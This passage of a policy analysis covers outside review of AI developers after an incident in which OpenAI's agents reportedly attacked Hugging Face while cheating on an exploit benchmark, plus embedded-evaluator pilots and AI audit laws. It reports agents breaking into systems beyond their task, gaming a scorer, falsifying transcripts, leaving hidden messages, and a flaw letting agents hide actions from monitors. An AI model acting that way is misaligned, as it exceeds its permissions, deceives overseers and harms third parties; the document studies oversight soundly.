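The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for setting a strong precedent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

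### OpenAI's changes

Wijk and colleagues divide their report into their main findings, an account of the investigation and its limits, and answers to the seven questions. The report has no section of recommendations to OpenAI, which is understandable because OpenAI's plans were out of scope. Readers therefore can't compare recommendations with changes, as they could with METR's account of the gpt-oss review. They can only look for changes that seem to respond to a finding.

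OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. The company planned to strengthen the security of its research systems, expand its monitoring of models' reasoning, improve alignment training and reorganise its response to incidents. It wrote that METR and Redwood's assessment had "informed its own analysis", and that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped to identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. OpenAI does not say which changes came from which adviser.

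In the table, a change counts as tied to outside advice only if OpenAI or a reviewer connects that particular change to a request or recommendation. "Unclear" means there is some sign of outside influence, such as a matching finding or a general credit to advisers, but not enough to tell whether outside advice led to the change.

| Change by OpenAI | Evidence about its origin | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
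| Broader set of transcripts for the investigators | The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI supplied most of what they wanted by mid-August | Tied to outside advice |
| Strict controls on the configuration of research systems | OpenAI announced them on 21 July, eight days before its agreement with METR and Redwood | Announced without attribution |
| Stronger isolation of test environments and networks | OpenAI credits its advisers with help on technology in general | Unclear |
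| Monitoring of models' reasoning in more training and tests | OpenAI was expanding its own programme; METR had found in May that the method was likely to work | Unclear |
| Training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible | Wijk and colleagues connected impossible tasks with cheating, and so did OpenAI's own analysis | Unclear |
| Clearer rules on who can stop a test | OpenAI cites the warnings it missed, and credits its advisers with help on procedures in general | Unclear |
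| More alignment material early in training | OpenAI says it was already developing many of its alignment methods before the incident | Announced without attribution |
| Two-week pause in some training | OpenAI cites the incident, its security work and its upcoming model Astra | Announced without attribution |

The only change clearly tied to outside advice concerns the investigation itself. The investigators say OpenAI did not supply the broader data at first but later supplied most of it. They kept a dated record of their request, OpenAI's first reply and the result. Nobody has published a comparable record for any of the safety measures.

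The finding on impossible tasks comes close to being a recommendation. In ExploitGym, agents must break into software through a particular flaw, but its creators estimate that around 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. OpenAI's own figures support this, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI responded by expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This is a sensible response to the problem the investigators described, but OpenAI could easily have arrived at it without them.

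The investigation may have had more influence on how OpenAI explained the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version did not check for this. In its August summary, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a main cause, but added that many agents that had had the right answer for days kept attacking because of their beliefs about the scorer. This explanation is closer to the investigators' account, and OpenAI had been reading their drafts since 1 August. But OpenAI was also analysing the same transcripts, so it may have reached this view independently.

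The outside report also included information that OpenAI had left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report didn't include the specific prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues don't reproduce the prompt either, but they say it clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. That makes it harder to blame the attack on vague instructions.

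### Why credit is hard to assign after an incident

Advice makes a difference if the developer would otherwise have done something else, or done the same thing later. In the gpt-oss review, a draft existed from before the advice, though OpenAI kept it confidential. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was revising its plans from day to day while reviewers, security consultants, the victim and the press commented, so there was no settled plan to compare with the result.

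Most of them also broadly wanted closer monitoring. METR had already reported in May that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work. On 21 July, OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". When OpenAI announced broader monitoring on 18 August, the change matched both this outside advice and its own earlier statement. METR could reasonably say that OpenAI had done what its findings implied, though OpenAI could also reasonably say that it would have done so anyway.

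OpenAI had another reason to act. It had determined that Astra, which it says had no part in the attack, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to both Astra and the break-in. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. In its technical report eight days later, OpenAI introduced several groups of safeguards by explaining what the incident had demonstrated or reinforced. Both accounts can be true if the measures had several causes, but they give different impressions of how much OpenAI learned from the attack.

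METR and Redwood's investigation can't have prompted the controls that OpenAI announced on 21 July, because it had not yet begun. CrowdStrike might have prompted them, since OpenAI says it had been working with external advisers since the early days of its response. It is hard to tell from the dates what prompted the measures of 18 August, because by then OpenAI had received several drafts from the investigators and had also spent four weeks on its own inquiry.

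A specific recommendation is easier to trace than a general one. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test or training run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. If an adviser had publicly proposed that rule with the same time limit, few people would think the match was a coincidence. Advice to "monitor agents more closely" is so obvious that a developer's adopting it wouldn't show that the adviser had influenced the decision. Outside reviewers who want to know whether they have any influence therefore have a reason to record exactly what they asked for and when, even if everyone already agrees on the general direction.

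For people exposed to the next incident, whether the fixes work matters more than who thought of them. The evidence that they work also comes mostly from OpenAI. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from the attack to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the same attack in a replay is a fairly easy test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee have reviewed the remediation work, but METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess it.

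## Evaluators inside the companies, September to December 2026

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for every transcript they read, whereas an employee could have searched for them. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to put outsiders in something like an employee's position by admitting embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems or staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

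Apollo Research argued for such access later that month, saying that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The dates support this, since the agents began leaving one another messages while OpenAI was still training the model that led the attack.

"Employee-like" access has no fixed meaning, since large companies keep some secrets from most of their own staff. METR gave a more precise standard in an October proposal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the company's training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

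### OpenAI's principles and its summer pilot

On 22 September, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts, wrote it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity, such as training a model or using it internally. A safety case combines several safety claims, each specific enough to test against evidence. OpenAI says a safety case should also state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. In its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had asked Anthropic for testable claims, because general assurances are hard for a reviewer to check.

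OpenAI expected several assessors to each examine the parts of a safety case that matched their expertise. They would ask whether the evidence supports the claims, whether training rewards deception, and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. The last question is hard to answer from outside because staff can ignore a rule even when it is clearly documented. OpenAI also wanted assessors to test its safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work, and to study how agents deal with access controls and isolated test environments under realistic conditions.

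Under the principles, a developer gets time to fix what assessors find before they publish, and it may request redactions. The delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit until the company closes it, but less sense for a badly worded staff survey or a weak inference, which publication doesn't make more dangerous. A delay also gives the company time to fix a problem so that the published report reads as if it never existed. METR avoided this with Anthropic by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised text, and an embedded evaluator could avoid it by giving the date it reported each problem.

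OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation by then, but the public learned of it only in October. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The pilot overlapped with the Hugging Face attack investigation, whose terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and did not let them take the devices it lent them out of the building.

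METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The investigators of the attack had been able to note deletions in their report, so METR and Redwood had weaker rights to describe what was missing, despite their deeper access. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

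OpenAI said that the pilot's findings "helped strengthen safeguards" while it was expanding its monitoring system. It also told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the patches. These statements connect outside work to at least some of the changes OpenAI made that summer, but OpenAI did not specify which patch addressed which finding. Systems that OpenAI does not count as production safeguards may also still have unpatched weaknesses.

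### Accenture and the evaluators' open letter

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

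Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture therefore has two reasons to avoid a damaging report. Accenture might lose the evaluation contract, and the report might drive customers away from products Accenture has an interest in promoting. The second is probably the more serious problem, because it would remain even if someone else paid.

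A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. That standard allows a fee for the evaluation itself. Accountants have long worked under a similar compromise, in which companies pay their own auditors but face limits on what else they can buy from them. Accenture would apparently not meet the standard because of the joint business group.

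Anthropic's choice has some merit. Accenture has far more staff than any of the nonprofits in this field, and it could survive losing a client, while a small evaluator that depends on that client's fees might not. But if a joint business counts as a financial interest, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would bar Accenture from doing a full external review of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. METR, which already works without payment, was investigating cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR credits the assessment with raising concern about how close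 the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own.

Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but evaluators still depend on developers for future access. The Hugging Face investigators had admitted that this dependence affected some of their drafting. An embedded evaluator has more access to lose than someone who tests a public model from home.

### The October dismissals

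In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them said the dismissals were linked to their communication with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information. Both statements could be true, because showing an evaluator an internal document without permission counts as mishandling it under most companies' rules.

Whether such a dismissal is justified depends on what the employee shared and what the evaluator was entitled to see. If the information was a trade secret unrelated to safety, most employers would have disciplined the employee. If it was evidence that a safety claim was false, the employer would have punished someone for helping to make the assessment accurate.

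OpenAI's written protections don't clearly cover the second case. OpenAI says in its background on its Raising Concerns Policy that it prohibits retaliation against people who raise issues and that employees may make disclosures to government agencies, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. It has also run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. An evaluator such as METR is neither a government agency nor an internal channel. Employees therefore need to know exactly what an embedded evaluator's agreement permits before they speak to the evaluator, especially after October.

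### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced what it called the first phase of embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI also said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

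The tasks and access differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
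| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing the inside of models | Interpretability researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |

Apollo studies what it calls subversion, in which a model undermines its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the systems meant to control them. There is some evidence that this could happen. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

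According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine four things:

- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls
- whether tests can provoke subversion
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

These questions probably come from Apollo, which had published a post on 1 October about four claims on this subject that every safety case must make. If so, Apollo got the questions it wanted, but reviewers don't always get what they want. METR, for example, had to fit its gpt-oss recommendations within OpenAI's guidelines.

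Apollo also knows OpenAI's methods from earlier joint research. One project showed that a model can increasingly favour what its grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. Another tested OpenAI's training against scheming. This experience should help Apollo find problems quickly, but it will be judging some methods it worked on with OpenAI.

METR has more freedom within a narrower area. OpenAI says, in the part of its announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that METR would set its own priorities within the selected run and could revise its searches and experiments as it went along. This matters because evaluators often can't identify the most useful question until they see the first results. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned on their last visit that agents had falsified transcripts. But the wording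 is tentative, since OpenAI only "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only preliminarily agreed to the second, another test of its monitoring systems.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's advice may well lead to more changes at OpenAI than any other evaluator's, because the researchers who receive it can act on it the same day. For the same reason, outsiders will probably find it harder to trace than the other evaluators' advice.

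Transluce has published the most complete terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says that it accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for screening outsiders who will see unreleased models, though a company could also use them to keep out a known critic.

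If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's release decisions. If those steps fail, it may also approach the committee directly. This is better than arguing with the team under assessment, but the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so no outsider decides the dispute.

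OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually restricts people from moving straight between an evaluator and a company interested in what they know. Reuters had reported that AI companies feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, which is an obvious concern for OpenAI. The public's concern is that an evaluator hoping for a job at OpenAI might go easy on the company.

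Apollo announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and has since done so. If a developer that Apollo assesses became a major customer for Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, Apollo would face the kind of conflict the open letter warns about.

### Redactions and results that evaluators can't publish

Press reports of the agreements differ on whether OpenAI can suppress unfavourable results. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. UA.News, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives the same three grounds but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable.

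Both reports concern what OpenAI shows Apollo. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo explained what it may tell the public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It will publish two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on its other three questions, and each will list the questions it couldn't assess.

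So Apollo could publish the conclusion that OpenAI's training had encouraged subversion, but it might have to leave out the training data that led to that conclusion. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgement, and if OpenAI disputed the conclusion, Apollo could not show its best evidence. Apollo's right to publish is still much stronger than an assessor's would be under the 2025 contract excerpts, which let OpenAI refuse publication for any reason.

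Transluce has editorial control over its report and will say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, its agreement prevents it from publishing any results, good or bad, about internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one such model, but its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released.

This restriction excludes some of the most important cases, such as the internal model that led the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce had found under these terms that OpenAI's tests failed to detect that model's deceptive behaviour, it could have told the company, but it could have published the finding only if the same weakness also showed up with a released model. OpenAI may worry about revealing the abilities of future products to competitors, but it could address this by delaying publication or by letting Transluce describe the test's weakness without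 describing the model.

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so a serious finding would at least reach people who could act on it. The public would find it hard to discover whether they had.

### When OpenAI declines to confirm a fact

Some of the most useful things an evaluator learns come from conversation. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

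Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that, for one week of a training run, the automated grader gave full marks to a model that had switched off its own monitor. This would be strong evidence against the claim that training did not encourage subversion. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account, and there are three possible outcomes.

| What happens | What Apollo may tell the public |
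|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the fact | The fact |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the scores in the training records | The fact, though OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo can't establish the fact another way | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

The third outcome is the difficult one. Apollo could presumably write that OpenAI had declined to attest to a statement about rewards in training, and that Apollo therefore couldn't conclude that training was free of bad incentives. It probably couldn't write that OpenAI had declined to attest that the grader rewarded the model for switching off its monitor, because that would disclose the fact itself. Readers would know roughly what kind of information was missing but would have to guess the details.

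They could easily guess wrong. The engineer might have misremembered, or confused a small experiment with the main run. The statement might be true but reveal a valuable training method, or it might be true and embarrassing. OpenAI could make its refusals much more informative by saying whether it disputed the fact or only considered it confidential.

Some rule of this kind is necessary, because an evaluator that published everything it heard informally would soon publish something false. But attestation now has a different function than it did when METR evaluated GPT-5. In that evaluation, OpenAI's statements added to what METR knew. Now Apollo may already have the information, and OpenAI can keep it out of the public report by declining to attest to it.

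Whether Apollo can confirm the fact by itself depends on what it can see. The pilot covers agreed claims, particular models and particular periods, according to UA.News. If the week in question fell within the agreed period, Apollo could look up the scores and might not need an attestation. Otherwise, the engineer's account might be its only evidence. OpenAI's power to decline an attestation therefore matters more when Apollo's access is narrow.

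The procedure also risks exposing the engineer. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what someone has told Apollo, and could probably identify that person if only a few people knew. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An employee therefore can't safely use this procedure to report a problem without management knowing.

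### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics argued that these terms broke Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared this to being an employee who can discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list.

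Her point about conversation is that employees "help you find your blind spots". A colleague may mention that the team dropped a test last month because it kept failing, which an evaluator working only from documents might not think to ask about. The messages would also have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs and decided that testing could continue.

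Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, objected that OpenAI could influence who carried out an assessment, whom the assessors spoke to and what they investigated, and could set different terms for each organisation. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Developers rarely acknowledge publicly that they accepted only part of what an evaluator asked for. The footnote would be more useful if OpenAI had said which parts it left out and why.

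The evaluators did not claim to have the access Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that it had more access than outside evaluators had generally had before, but that this was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not finalised the details.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could obtain statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to the safety claims being assessed.

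This is a fair defence of starting small, since nobody had run a programme like this before and six outsiders with unlimited access to every system would be a security risk. But Altman had offered something different. An employee-like evaluator could decide that an unexpected system was important and examine it, while under OpenAI's approach the company has to agree first. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had created it voluntarily and the partners were credible, but he concluded that it did not meet the September pledge. He noted that OpenAI's announcement referred to the White House accord but not to the pledge, and he hoped that OpenAI would build on the pilot to meet the full commitment.

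By early December, the limits were reportedly causing problems. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The site also reported that Apollo considered the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation, and that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and its account may have lost some context, so readers should not rely heavily on it. If it is accurate, Apollo could finish four months of work unable to say much about the three of its four questions that extend beyond training.

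The complaint would also show the value of what Apollo calls "meta-transparency", the right it had secured from OpenAI to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have had to accept narrower access in silence or walk away.

### Whether OpenAI must answer its evaluators

None of the terms that Apollo and Transluce describe requires OpenAI to respond publicly to a recommendation. The terms cover what the evaluators can see, what they can publish and how they can complain. OpenAI's own protocols have six headings: scoping, the working environment, oversight and disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, and publication. A duty to reply could fall under one of them, but it has no heading of its own. As of July, Anthropic's policy on external review had no such duty.

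Transluce comes closest to keeping the kind of record needed. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

This record covers requests about the assessment. If Transluce recommends that OpenAI replace a weak test for deception, the published terms do not commit anyone to recording whether OpenAI did so. Transluce could record this in its report, since it controls the content, but a report written at the end of six weeks can't show what OpenAI does in the following six months. The assessment planned for 2027 would be an opportunity to check.

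The time OpenAI gets to fix problems before an evaluator publishes could also produce useful information. To use that time, the company has to learn about a problem, decide what to do and perhaps make a change, so by publication day it should have at least a provisional answer to each serious finding. It can keep those answers private, as Anthropic did with many of its replies to METR.

Transluce's pilot was due to run until about the middle of January 2027. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI, announced in mid-November, would run until at least March. Apollo's report on training incentives may come sooner, because OpenAI has divided the work into two stages. OpenAI could then answer the first report while Apollo was still working there and could check whether the answer was true.

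## What the law requires and what company comparisons show

Apollo and Transluce negotiated their terms with OpenAI, which was free to offer worse ones or none. Legislators and regulators have begun to set minimum terms that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Four questions help to compare their rules:

- Must an outsider review the developer's evaluations?
- Must the developer disclose that a review took place?
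- Must it disclose what the reviewer recommended?
- Must it say how it responded?

| Rule | Date of effect | Outside review of evaluations? | Disclosure of the review? | Disclosure of recommendations? | Disclosure of the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Legal duties behind it since August 2025 | Yes, with two exemptions | Yes, to the regulator | To the regulator, if an evaluator's available report contains them | Only whether outside input informed the decision |
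| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Yes, to the public, in summary | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Yes, to the public, in summary | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | No, but a yearly audit of legal compliance | Yes, to the public | Only the auditor's, with redactions | No |
| California SB 813 | State criteria due by January 2028 | No | No | No | No |
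| California AB 1405 | Auditor registry due by January 2029 | No | No | No; the audited company gets the report | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary promise of an outside auditor | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

No rule in the table requires a developer to tell the public how it responded to a recommendation. The European rules come closest to requiring a response, but that response goes to a regulator. Illinois will make some recommendations public, but they will concern legal compliance, not the quality of a developer's tests.

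### Europe's reports to the AI Office

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies can sign the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. Appendix 3.4 covers the skills and resources of evaluation teams. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own staff. The outsiders have to run tests, so a methodology review alone would not satisfy this requirement.

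The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. One applies if the developer shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the Code. This comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, and under the exemption no outsider would look for an inherited mistake.

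The other exemption is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. This is a real possibility, since METR alone accounts for a large share of the published reviews since 2025. But a developer can also make the search harder, because a good evaluator may refuse a job with too little time or access.

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. This report should document external evaluations and the developer's own risk analysis, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code also calls for developers to provide any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. An official could therefore read a recommendation in the evaluator's own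 words and ask the developer about it.

The Code also requires the developer to explain how it decided to proceed and whether input from outsiders informed the decision. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a response to that input, but a developer can comply while disclosing very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could truthfully have answered "yes" without disclosing anything about the 11 recommendations it did not act on.

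The public will usually learn less than the AI Office. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A signatory might therefore give the AI Office an evaluator's full recommendation but leave it out of the published summary.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise, among other things, assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (DLA Piper, 2025). New York adopted the same wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed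 the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

A developer could probably meet this requirement in one sentence, such as by saying that two outside organisations tested the model for three weeks. It would not have to name them or say what they advised. Had these laws applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic might have had to summarise Apollo's results, if Apollo's tests counted as assessments under Anthropic's safety framework. But the New York text does not require developers to publish recommendations, such as Apollo's advice against deploying the snapshot, which Anthropic published voluntarily.

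Neither state requires a developer to use outside evaluators for a particular model. In New York, a large developer must publish a framework that describes in detail how it handles a list of subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A developer could presumably comply by stating that it plans to use third parties rarely.

The laws also leave out many models. New York's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 operations in training, and a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if every chip ran at 2 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 15% of the threshold. So gpt-oss-120b,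 which has the fullest public list of adopted and rejected recommendations, probably wouldn't have needed a transparency report.

New York's law also doesn't require developers to publish reports on models they use only internally. The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to others, and giving evaluators access doesn't count. For internal use, a large developer must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack, so this rule would not have required it to publish a report on the model, although the state might have received a summary.

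Two other provisions could matter more for outside advice than the disclosure rule. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have adopted a reviewer's recommendation. Not mentioning the recommendation carries much less risk, so the ban may make cautious lawyers prefer that developers say nothing about it.

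The other provision requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company promised in its framework to respond publicly to every outside recommendation, New York could enforce that promise. The company could still withdraw it, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The provision doesn't require developers to make such a promise, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason not to.

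### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, describes one of them, SB 813, as the first framework in the nation for outside assessments of AI safety.

SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. The agency must consider whether an organisation has qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions and make recommendations without being controlled by the company it assesses. A designated organisation may charge reasonable market rates, but its fee can't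 depend on the result.

The law doesn't require developers to hire a designated organisation to audit them. Its main incentive to do so is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A company might therefore pay for an audit to help defend itself later. That gives it a reason to want a favourable report, and perhaps to fix what the auditor criticises, but no duty to publish either the criticism or the fix. The designated organisations must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to include what they recommended to their clients.

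The companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The auditor must give the audited company a signed report, but the digest includes no requirement that anyone publish it.

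The legislature weakened this bill before settling on the final version. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and would have required the state to keep certain reports while an auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterward. According to its digest, the final version only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends, unless the general ban on relationships that impair independence covers the case.

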